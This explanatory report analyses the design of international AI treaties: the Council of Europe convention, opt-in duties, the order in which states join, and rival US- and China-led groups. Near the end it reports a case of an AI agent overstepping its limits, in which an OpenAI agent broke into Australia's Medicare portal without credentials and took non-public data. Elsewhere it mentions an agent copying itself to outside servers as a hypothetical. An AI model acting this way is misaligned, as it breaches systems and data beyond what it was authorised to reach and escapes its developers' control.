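The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, began negotiating its AI convention in 2022. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several other non-members took part as observers. Early drafts covered both public bodies and private companies. The draft of July 2023 dropped that wording, and disagreement over what should replace it nearly ended the talks.

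By January 2024 the two sides were at a stalemate, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. They wanted an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover a state's companies only if that state chose to include them. The EU wanted companies covered unless a state opted out.

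In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) found from interviews with people involved that the American position had a domestic cause. Congress had not settled how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies, so American negotiators had no law to back a wider promise. An opt-in also spared the United States the embarrassment of openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. The EU had less at stake at home because its AI Act would regulate European companies regardless of the convention. Several member states, including Germany and France, put wide membership ahead of an ambitious text.

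Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed, but the final text is a little stricter than a pure opt-in. Article 3(1)(a) requires every party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3(1)(b) also requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from other private actors. Each party must declare, at the latest when it ratifies, whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by "taking other appropriate measures". The article doesn't say which option applies if a party fails to declare.

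The second option can require very little. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) includes non-binding guidance and industry self-regulation agreements among the possible measures, so a government could plausibly point to voluntary company pledges. A party may also amend its declaration at any time. A state that began by applying the full obligations to companies could therefore switch to the looser option after an election without leaving the convention. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's parliamentary assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

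### Three declarations and one ratification

Only three of the convention's signatories have declared how they will treat companies.

| Signatory | Date | How it will treat private actors | Ratified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply the convention's principles and obligations | No |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures | No |
| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act | Yes |

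Norway's declaration is one sentence and sets no limits. The EU chose the same option but tied it to a law it already had, and to companies that market, provide or use AI systems in the EU. That wording does not clearly cover training a model that the company has not yet released. Ukraine repeated the treaty's wording without naming any measure, so its companies can't tell from the declaration what they will have to do. It also excluded Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regains control of it.

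The 23 October 2026 copy of the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification. The ratification is the EU's, which Council of Europe (2026) announced on the day it took place. News reports up to early December mentioned no others.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. No EU country has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the fifteen Council members that have, including Britain, Switzerland and San Marino. If four more signatories, including three of these fifteen, had ratified in December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

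Some web pages describe the treaty as already in force. In August 2025, Werner updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) to give a start date of 1 November 2025 and name Britain, France and Norway among the ratifiers. The Dutch database lists Britain and Norway only as signatories and does not list France. The treaty could not have taken effect in March 2026, another date given online, because not even the EU had ratified it by then.

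Domestic approval accounts for part of the delay, but Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) also gives a more political reason. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will start interpreting it and watching how governments carry it out. Until then, a signatory gets the reputation of supporting a binding AI treaty while giving up almost nothing. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", meaning a text that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal.

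Hoxtell expected the convention to reach five ratifications but thought the United States was highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. China took no part in the negotiations. It could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the parties unanimously agree to invite it.

### What the convention leaves out

The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities are still expected to respect international law and democratic institutions. The two main negotiators reversed their usual roles on this point. The United States wanted to include national security, partly because doing so would have made it harder for governments that violate human rights to join, while the European Commission had no mandate from its member states to agree.

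Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what worries people about frontier AI happens at this stage. A company could train the largest model in history and keep it in the laboratory without triggering the convention's main duties. But the exception for risky testing would probably apply if the company tested an AI agent by giving it access to a real hospital's records.

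The convention does not limit training, provide for inspections of data centres or require countries to report how much compute they have. Parties must require testing before a system's first use only "where appropriate", and must consider whether some uses need a ban but do not have to impose one. The provision closest to frontier safety requires parties to exchange information, as appropriate, on significant effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that arise in research. This duty applies despite the convention's research exemption.

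If the United States ratified the convention, it could choose "other appropriate measures" for companies and leave out defence and national security. It could also use the one reservation the convention allows, which lets a federal state limit what it promises on behalf of its constituent states. The firm duties would then fall mainly on federal civilian agencies, and an American AI developer would come under them chiefly as a government contractor.

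### Optional inspections of nuclear sites

The IAEA has offered states an optional, wider form of inspection since 1997. Its ordinary inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty focus on nuclear material a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. The Agency then wrote a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the Protocol also reports activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture, and admits inspectors to more places at short notice.

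By 2025, more than 140 states had brought into force an Additional Protocol to their nuclear safeguards agreements. They include Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have large nuclear industries, and all EU members. The United States accepted one with an exclusion for national security. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had not accepted one. Some states had outside incentives to accept. Australia made the protocol a condition for buying its uranium, and in 2011 the main nuclear exporters agreed to require it, or a suitable regional arrangement, before selling the most sensitive technology.

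Iran used the IAEA's Additional Protocol as a bargaining chip. It signed in December 2003, after its secret enrichment sites were exposed, and followed the protocol without ratifying it until February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran applied the protocol again from January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol a second time in February 2021. The IAEA could then no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making, although Iran was still bound to accept ordinary inspections.

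Each time, inspectors lost the wider access during a political crisis, when other governments most needed to know what Iran was doing. Optional inspections of AI data centres would have the same weakness if a state could end them quickly and keep the other benefits of membership.

### The World Court and the crime of aggression

The International Court of Justice settles legal disputes between states that consent to its jurisdiction. Under the optional clause in Article 36(2) of its Statute, a state can accept jurisdiction in advance over disputes with any other state that has done the same. About 75 of the UN's 193 members do so, many with exceptions. The clause is reciprocal, so if Britain excludes a type of dispute, a state that Britain sues can rely on the same exclusion.

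Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still accepts the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction under the optional clause. France withdrew in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued it over American support for armed rebels, the United States tried to exclude disputes with Central American states with immediate effect. The Court held it to the six months' notice it had promised in 1946. In 1985 the United States gave notice that it was ending its acceptance altogether. A notice period can therefore prevent a state from withdrawing to avoid an imminent case, but it doesn't stop the state from leaving before later cases are brought.

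The rules on aggression show how much can depend on the default. At a 2010 conference in Kampala, the parties to the Rome Statute agreed on amendments that let the International Criminal Court try leaders who launch an illegal war. Under one article, the Court can act against a party's leaders unless that state has opted out, but under the Statute's general rule on amendments, it can't act against nationals of a party that has not accepted the amendment. If a party neither accepted the amendments nor opted out, and then invaded a neighbour that had ratified them, its leaders could be tried under the first provision but not the second.

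Britain, France, Japan and some others insisted on the second reading. In December 2017 the parties adopted it in the resolution that activated the Court's jurisdiction over aggression from July 2018. This turned what had looked like an opt-out clause into what was, in practice, an opt-in for parties. Fewer than half of the Court's members had accepted it by 2025. Non-parties are exempt even if they invade a party, unless the Security Council refers the case, so the Court can't try Russian leaders for aggression against Ukraine.

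### Do the states that accept change anything?

The states that accept an optional duty may be those that needed to change least. Liechtenstein, the first state to ratify the aggression amendments, is an extreme case of this selection problem because it has had no army since 1868. If seven out of ten states already inspect their AI laboratories and only those seven opt in to a duty to do so, all seven will comply and the other three will not, so the duty will look extremely effective even though no government has done anything new.

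The EU fits this pattern. It is the only party that has ratified the convention, and it had already passed a comprehensive AI law when it signed. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025), five weeks before the signing. European officials knew during the talks that complying with the Act would satisfy the convention. When the EU signed, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", according to Eunews. Ratifying may still make the Act harder to weaken later, but nobody can observe that effect yet.

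Political scientists have studied this problem most closely using an optional duty in the rules of the International Monetary Fund, under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted the duty later imposed fewer restrictions than those that had not. Jana von Stein replied that the Fund encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting, so the states that accepted were mostly those that were going to comply anyway. When she allowed for this, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared states that had accepted with similar states that had not, and still found an effect.

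The nuclear case offers some evidence that optional duties do more than attract states that already comply. After South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in 2004, the country disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. South Korea had accepted the protocol voluntarily, and it brought to light something ordinary inspections had missed. But South Korea was a close American ally with strong reasons to keep its nuclear trade, and a government with a real weapons programme might have refused the protocol.

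The best test of whether opting in to an AI treaty changes a state's behaviour would be to compare what the state does in the following year with its earlier plans. Cancelling a large training run or opening a closed laboratory would be good evidence of a change. The number of acceptances would be poor evidence, particularly if most came from states that train no frontier models.

### Splitting an AI treaty into core and optional duties

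A looser version of the invented Training Limits Treaty could have one core duty and two optional ones. Every party would have to report serious AI incidents, such as an agent escaping its developer's control. Each party could also choose to accept foreign inspections of its data centres, a ceiling on training compute, both or neither. As before, only Arden and Dunmere can train frontier models. The table shows what happens if Arden accepts everything and Dunmere does not.

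| What Dunmere declines | Incident reporting | Inspections | Training ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Works, but nobody can check Dunmere's reports | Cover only Arden | Lasts only if Arden trusts Dunmere |
| The ceiling | Works | Show what Dunmere trains but can't stop it | Fails |
| Both | Works, but nobody can check Dunmere's reports | Cover only Arden, which will probably end them | Fails |
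| The whole treaty | Works in part | Cover only Arden, which will probably end them | Fails |

Incident reporting loses the least value when some states opt out, because each report is useful by itself. If Arden reports that an agent copied itself to outside servers, every other developer can look for the same fault. Even if Dunmere stays out completely, a hospital or bank in another country can tell its own government about harm from one of Dunmere's models. The parties would still miss failures that Dunmere's companies caught before release, and those may give the earliest warning. To discourage Dunmere from reading everyone else's reports while sharing none, the parties could share detailed reports only with states that contribute their own.

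The ceiling fails because Arden would be restraining itself alone. In the earlier two-state example, Arden gains 4 if both states comply but loses 4 if it complies and Dunmere doesn't. Arden would be better off with no ceiling, no matter how many states without frontier developers had accepted one.

If Dunmere accepts the ceiling but refuses inspections, whether Arden stays in the agreement depends on *p*, its estimate of the chance that Dunmere is complying. Arden's expected gain from staying is 8*p* − 4, compared with 0 if the agreement collapses, so it stays only if it thinks Dunmere is more likely than not to be complying. Arden might put the chance at 90 per cent with good inspections and expect to gain 3.2, but at 40 per cent without them and expect to lose 0.8. The two duties therefore belong in one package, unless Arden can monitor Dunmere in another way, such as through satellite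 images or records of chip sales.

If membership required accepting that package, Dunmere might stay out altogether, and the other members would lose its incident reports. Arden could instead accept the package but have its acceptance take effect only while Dunmere's does. Similarly, since 2017 Britain has accepted World Court cases about nuclear disarmament only if the other four nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have also consented and are taking part. That condition has kept such cases away from Britain, and Arden's acceptance might never take effect either. But Arden would not have to stop alone, and Dunmere could bring the ceiling into force by filing a single declaration.

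Declining a duty should also have consequences inside the treaty. If Dunmere could refuse the ceiling and still vote on where to set it, it could push for a level that slowed Arden. The parties could restrict that vote to states that have accepted the ceiling, and sell advanced chips only to states that have accepted inspections, much as nuclear exporters require the Additional Protocol. Under both rules, a government that isn't ready for anything more could still take part in incident reporting.

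## Starting with a few states, and the rival groups now forming

A government that isn't ready for a training ceiling could also stay outside while others write the rules, then join once it has seen them work. Some political scientists recommend that a few committed states agree on strict duties first and admit others only when they accept the same duties.

Inviting every state at once risks a weak treaty, because the least willing states may sign nothing stronger. Political scientists call this a trade-off between breadth, the number of states taking part, and depth, how much the treaty makes each of them change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that admitting members in sequence greatly reduces the trade-off, so large groups that began small tend to have deeper agreements than groups that began large. They tested the idea on the history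 of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements.

### Why the order of joining can matter

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the argument with eleven states, numbered from the one that prefers the strictest rule to the one that prefers the loosest. Members choose a single rule for everyone by simple majority vote. The middle member's preferred rule wins because a majority would choose it over any stricter or looser one. If all eleven states join, they adopt the rule state 6 prefers, but if only states 1 to 5 join, they adopt the stricter rule state 3 prefers.

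The five founders gain no lasting advantage if the other six join later and can loosen the rule by simple majority, because state 6 is then the median member again. The advantage lasts only if existing rules are hard to change, and Downs and his co-authors assume that changing them takes a two-thirds majority. Suppose the founders choose their first rule by simple majority, any later change needs two thirds of the members, and the only options are the eleven states' favourite rules.

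| Members | Votes needed to loosen the founders' rule | Members that want it looser | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 1 to 5 | 4 | 2 | State 3's favourite |
| States 1 to 8 | 6 | 5 | State 3's favourite |
| States 1 to 9 | 6 | 6 | State 4's favourite |
| States 1 to 11 | 8 | 8 | State 4's favourite |

Once all eleven states have joined, seven would like to loosen the rule again, but loosening it takes eight. If all eleven had started together, they would have begun with the rule state 6 likes best and kept it. The membership ends up the same either way, but the rule is two places stricter when the group starts small.

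This does not explain why state 11 would join a group whose rule it dislikes. It may have changed its view, for example after an accident. Otherwise the members need an inducement, such as the chips and trade bans discussed earlier.

The European Community started with six states partly because others were unwilling to integrate as closely. Britain joined in 1973 and had to accept farm and budget rules it had not helped write. It then complained about its payments for years and won a rebate in 1984. A late joiner with enough influence can therefore renegotiate the founders' terms without a formal majority, and any late joiner with a frontier AI industry would have that much influence.

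### When each member has its own limit

Gilligan thinks the trade-off comes mostly from assuming that every member must follow an identical rule. Many treaties don't require this; the Kyoto Protocol, for example, gave industrialised states different emissions limits. If a reluctant state can have an easier target, letting it in need not loosen anyone else's.

In his model, one state proposes a treaty that names the states it invites and sets a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, the talks go to another round, perhaps with a different proposer. He works through an example with five polluting states. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit each and the fifth emits 2.

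| Emissions | Treaty among all five | Treaty without the heavy polluter |
|---|---|---|
| The proposing state | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other ordinary states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| The heavy polluter | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The heavy polluter is the least willing state and cuts by only a third, but its cut benefits the others a lot. With it included, they would gain more from the treaty than they need to accept it, so the proposer can get three of them to agree to deeper cuts.

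But the heavy polluter would rather be left out. On the model's scale, it loses 0.74 inside the treaty and 0.55 outside, where it can free ride. It signs only because a refusal by any invited state stops the whole treaty for that round. Gilligan acknowledges that this assumption is a limitation, since real treaties seldom need every invited state to join. His model shows that a treaty can include a reluctant member without weakening the others' commitments, but not how to get that member to sign.

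The record of trade treaties is mixed. Gilligan points out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade started in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the market economies of the time, and that nobody tried to keep out protectionist states such as India. A later statistical study, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, found that this agreement and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and that the effect shrank and became statistically insignificant as more joined. That fits the trade-off, but it could also be because the founders kept cutting tariffs while the newcomers did little. Many former colonies joined almost automatically, and members like these lower the average effect without weakening anyone else's obligations.

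Some duties in an AI treaty could vary in the way Gilligan describes, such as payments for inspectors or the date by which a state must register its chips. A training ceiling is less suited to this. Pollution adds up, so a large cut in one state makes up for a small cut in another. But much of the danger from frontier training comes from the most powerful model anyone builds, so extra restraint by Arden does not offset an enormous run in Dunmere. If Dunmere will sign only a ceiling ten times higher, the others must accept either that ceiling for everyone or a treaty that lets Dunmere pull ahead. The trade-off therefore still applies to the most important duty, which favours settling the ceiling in a small group.

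It is harder to say which small group should start. In the theory, the founders are the states most eager for strict rules. In AI, those may be states with no frontier developers, so a ceiling they agreed to would restrain nobody. An AI treaty has to start with states whose restraint or leverage matters, and three recent proposals differ on which states those are.

| | The two leaders first | Democracies first | Middle powers first |
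|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The United States and China | Democracies that trust one another | States without the means to win an AI race |
| Who governs | A council that begins with the two leaders | Member governments, coordinating their own rules | The middle powers |
| How others enter | Open to all, with council seats for a few | As trusted partners, with universal membership a distant aim | Superpowers may come in later |
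| Leverage over outsiders | No chips, then sanctions, then possibly force | Restricted access to chips | The chip equipment and memory that some of them make |

### The United States and China first

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a joint halt by the two countries, without global enforcement, would hold only until the next developer caught up, probably a couple of years later. They therefore want every state to join, and expect the United States and China to have enough influence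 to bring in nearly all of them.

The two leaders would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add other states with great power or special leverage over AI. The Council would stay small so that few governments have to agree before the rules change. Other states could join the treaty without a seat on the Council. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as in Miotti's draft, and accept monitoring of runs above 10²². They would also have to move any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

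A MIRI post on states that stay out describes incentives for them to join. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer states would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. Monitoring outsiders is most expensive at the start, when there are many of them and few members to pay for it. The United States and China would pay most of that early cost, so the system would already be built by the time a small state joined later.

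Members would cut off outsiders' access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and ban imports of their AI services. Members would also forbid their own citizens and companies to fund, teach or assist the banned research anywhere, so that a laboratory couldn't escape the treaty by moving its staff abroad. If an outsider still worked towards superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to cyber attacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. MIRI's *Summary* says the draft also recognises a right to narrow military operations against the outsider's facilities if nothing else works.

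The UN Charter, however, forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The United States and China hold only two of the five vetoes there, so Britain, France or Russia could still block authorisation. The threat would probably work against a small state with one suspicious data centre, but against a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia or India it would be either hard to believe or extremely dangerous to carry out. The two leaders would have to bring such states in by consent, and seats on the Council are the obvious thing to offer.

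Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither leading government was worried enough to agree to any of this. They propose building up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Democracies first

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a different first group, made up of democracies. Ryan (2026) summarises and objects to the proposal in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access. He also wants independent testers to examine powerful models domestically, and governments to have authority to block dangerous ones.

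Ryan replies that the dangers extend beyond the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with an AI model threatens people under any kind of government. He adds that inspectors need access to the places where the risk is, which may be in rival states, and that states are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. He points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. In his reading, Amodei's plan treats developing countries only as recipients of benefits, though many have weak health systems and cyber defences.

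A good answer to Ryan is that a forum that includes everyone can take years to agree on anything, as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show. Friendly governments already control most of the chip supply chain and could agree on common tests for new models without waiting for China. Other states would then have a working system to join, which is how staggered membership is supposed to operate.

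Ryan himself also raises the objection that rivals may never accept useful inspections for biological and cyber risks. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work. If nobody can check a rival's promises, less is lost by leaving that rival out. Ryan's response is to start work on verification earlier. Computing supports his case because a huge data centre is much harder to hide than a germ laboratory.

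Amodei's sequence works reasonably well for testing rules, since a model that a member has tested is safer whether or not China tests its own, but it works badly for a ceiling, which needs China from the start. The coalition is a first stage towards wider membership if any state that meets the safety rules can join. If entry depends on a state's form of government, or if the coalition exists partly to keep China behind, China gains nothing from restraint. Ryan describes universal membership in Amodei's plan as a longer-term aspiration, which gives Beijing little to work towards.

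### Middle powers first

The 2025 proposal *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls for a binding agreement among states that can neither win an AI race nor persuade a superpower to stop. It does not assume either superpower will cooperate at first. The alternative for these states, which the authors call the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope it still respects their sovereignty once its lead is too large for anyone to resist.

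These states have only a small share of the world's computing power, so their own restraint would change little. Their role in supplying chips matters more. According to MIRI, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the leading AI processors, and two South Korean companies and one American company supply most of the memory those processors need. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea withheld these supplies together, neither superpower could easily expand its computing power.

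They would be taking a great risk, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. An embargo would also do nothing about the chips already installed. Japan and South Korea, two of the most useful members, already belong to an American-led group on chip supplies. A milder version seems more realistic, in which middle powers agree on tests and incident reports now and promise to help enforce a ceiling if both the United States and China accept one. That would make a deal between the two countries easier to carry out, but they would still decide whether to have a ceiling.

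### What governments have agreed so far

None of the three plans exists. Governments have instead produced one treaty to create an AI organisation and several looser arrangements.

| Arrangement | Form | Participants | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty, signed from July 2026 | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | Cooperation on AI and wider access to it |
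| San Francisco Declaration | Political declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | Protecting AI supply chains |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Summit outcome, September 2026 | The United States and China | Talks on risks, and warnings about serious incidents |
| Shenzhen understanding | Oral, November 2026 | The United States and China | Keeping humans involved in military decisions |

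Twenty-nine states signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A government could support all of this without giving up any training runs, which helps explain how quickly membership has grown.

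Eight more states, including Brunei, Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Qianlong (2026), a Beijing news site. By 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, so a state could miss the ceremony and still become a founder. The ministry also said that China had been the first to ratify and that more countries were welcome, Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported. China's legislature had approved ratification three days earlier. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian agency Tatar-inform. This instruction suggests that China is the treaty's depositary as well as its initiator and host.

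The official announcements don't say how many ratifications the agreement needs or what a state must do to join later. These details will show whether China has a veto over new members or only a host's influence. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) dates the founding to the signing, but in November the Chinese ministry was still describing preparations to set the organisation up.

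Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supplies, has no treaty. VOA (2026) reports that the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The six later signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department announced it four days before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The ten countries say they will cooperate to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry needs. Such a declaration normally creates no legal duty, but a member that let chips leak to China could still have its next order refused.

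Pax Silica has grown by admitting states in sequence, as Downs and colleagues recommend, but its members promise to protect AI technology from others rather than to restrain their own developers.

The two leaders have meanwhile been talking directly. After their September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for the two sides to warn each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting in November, VOA reported that the channel was still not working and that the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

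After that meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA. An oral promise can still bind a state. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. But that court had a record of the minister's words, while the only account of this agreement is the American side's summary. Bessent also didn't specify whether "involved" means approving each strike or supervising a system that chooses its own targets.

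In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. The new understanding is broader but less firm, with fewer commitments that anyone could check. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so the talks are not yet a step towards a ceiling.

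### Merger, overlap or blocs

The Chinese-led and American-led groups have no common members so far. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* gives a full list of the first signatories. Supercar Blondie is an entertainment site, but its list includes every country that Xinhua names. None of the ten states behind the San Francisco Declaration is among those 29 or the eight that signed at the end of July. Countries in the same region have also joined different groups. Seven members of the Southeast Asian association ASEAN signed in China, while Singapore joined the American-led group.

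A merger is unlikely because the groups have different purposes. China's organisation offers developing countries training and access to AI, while Pax Silica protects an industrial supply chain, partly against China. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. The State Department had earlier said Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country.

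Neither side has announced anything that would stop a state from joining both groups, and a state could gain a lot by doing so. Suppose a Gulf state values the American-led group at 6, mostly for advanced chips, and the Chinese-led group at 3, for cheap models and a say in another set of standards. Joining both is worth 9 to it. If Washington made it choose, it would leave the Chinese-led group. But a state that valued the American-led group at 4 and the Chinese-led one at 5 would leave the American-led group, and Washington would lose its help against smuggling. An ultimatum keeps only the states that already lean towards the leader who issues it, so each leader has a reason to tolerate some overlap.

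Conflict is more likely over what a state does than over which groups it joins. The Emirati company G42 began removing Chinese hardware in 2023 to protect its access to American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following April. A state in both groups would likewise have to keep Chinese hardware out of any data centre that holds the best American chips. It could still take part in China's training programmes and standards meetings, so overlap between the groups seems most likely in general cooperation and least likely in advanced computing. If the United States and China both extended their demands to ordinary software and cloud services, the groups would become real blocs.

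Rival blocs wouldn't necessarily prevent a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union led opposing alliances, but in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a committee in Geneva. Other states then won changes, including a promise to negotiate on disarmament, before the treaty opened for signature the next year. A joint American and Chinese draft on frontier AI training could spread similarly, with each country persuading its own partners to join. A state in both groups would hear both sides of the bargaining and could ask for something in return for signing, such as its own inspectors or a guaranteed supply of computing power.

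## How much protection a treaty gives while some states stay out

While states are still bargaining over membership, a treaty protects people only through the restraint of its existing members, and how much that helps depends on the danger. A treaty that covers 80 per cent of frontier AI might remove most of one risk but hardly reduce another.

### Totals and weakest links

Barrett sorts global public goods, meaning benefits that reach every state whether or not it helped to provide them, by how states' efforts combine. Some depend on aggregate effort. Cutting a ton of carbon dioxide emissions, for example, helps the climate equally whichever country does it. Others are weakest-link goods, where the country that does least decides the result. Smallpox could spread again from any country that still had it, so no government could safely stop vaccinating until Somalia, the last country with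 the disease, eliminated it in 1977.

Accidents with AI systems in everyday use are close to the aggregate kind. If a treaty's safety rules cover 80 per cent of use and prevent half of the accidents there, accidents worldwide fall by 40 per cent. Each new member lowers the number a little more, and no single outsider cancels the gain. A state can also apply its rules to the foreign models that its own hospitals and banks use, so it gets some of this protection even if the developer's home state stays out.

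Loss of control and the release of dangerous open weights are closer to the weakest-link kind of risk, because one careless developer is enough to cause either. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it.

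"Weakest link" is a slight exaggeration because these disasters are partly a matter of chance. Suppose five developers can build dangerous systems, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. A treaty covers four of them and cuts each one's chance to 0.2 per cent. The table compares this case with one where the fifth developer is careless and has a 10 per cent annual chance.

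| | Outsider as careful as the rest | Careless outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without the treaty | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Yearly risk with the treaty | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Reduction | 71% | 37% |

A treaty with the same coverage gives about half as much protection if the missing developer is the careless one. Even in the better case, the risk adds up over time. An outsider with a 2 per cent chance each year has an 18 per cent chance over ten years, and a careless one has a 65 per cent chance.

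Rivalry between the leading countries poses a different kind of danger. An American laboratory that expects a Chinese competitor to release a model next month may cut its testing short, and the Chinese laboratory may do the same. If both governments join and can check each other, much of the pressure to rush disappears, even if a hundred other states stay out. If either government stays out, adding other members does little to reduce that pressure.

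### The Medicare portal

An accident can start with a developer in one country and do its damage in another. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

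*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the breach involved an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without an account or password, and retrieved non-public data.

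The breach did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay in reporting it is more worrying. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff didn't see the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

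OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

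A treaty that bound Australia but not the United States would not have prevented the breach, because the developer was American. Australia was also a founding member of the American-led Pax Silica, but those friendly relations didn't bring a faster warning. Australia would have needed a treaty requiring the United States to make its developers test agents safely and report accidents promptly, and only the United States can accept that duty.

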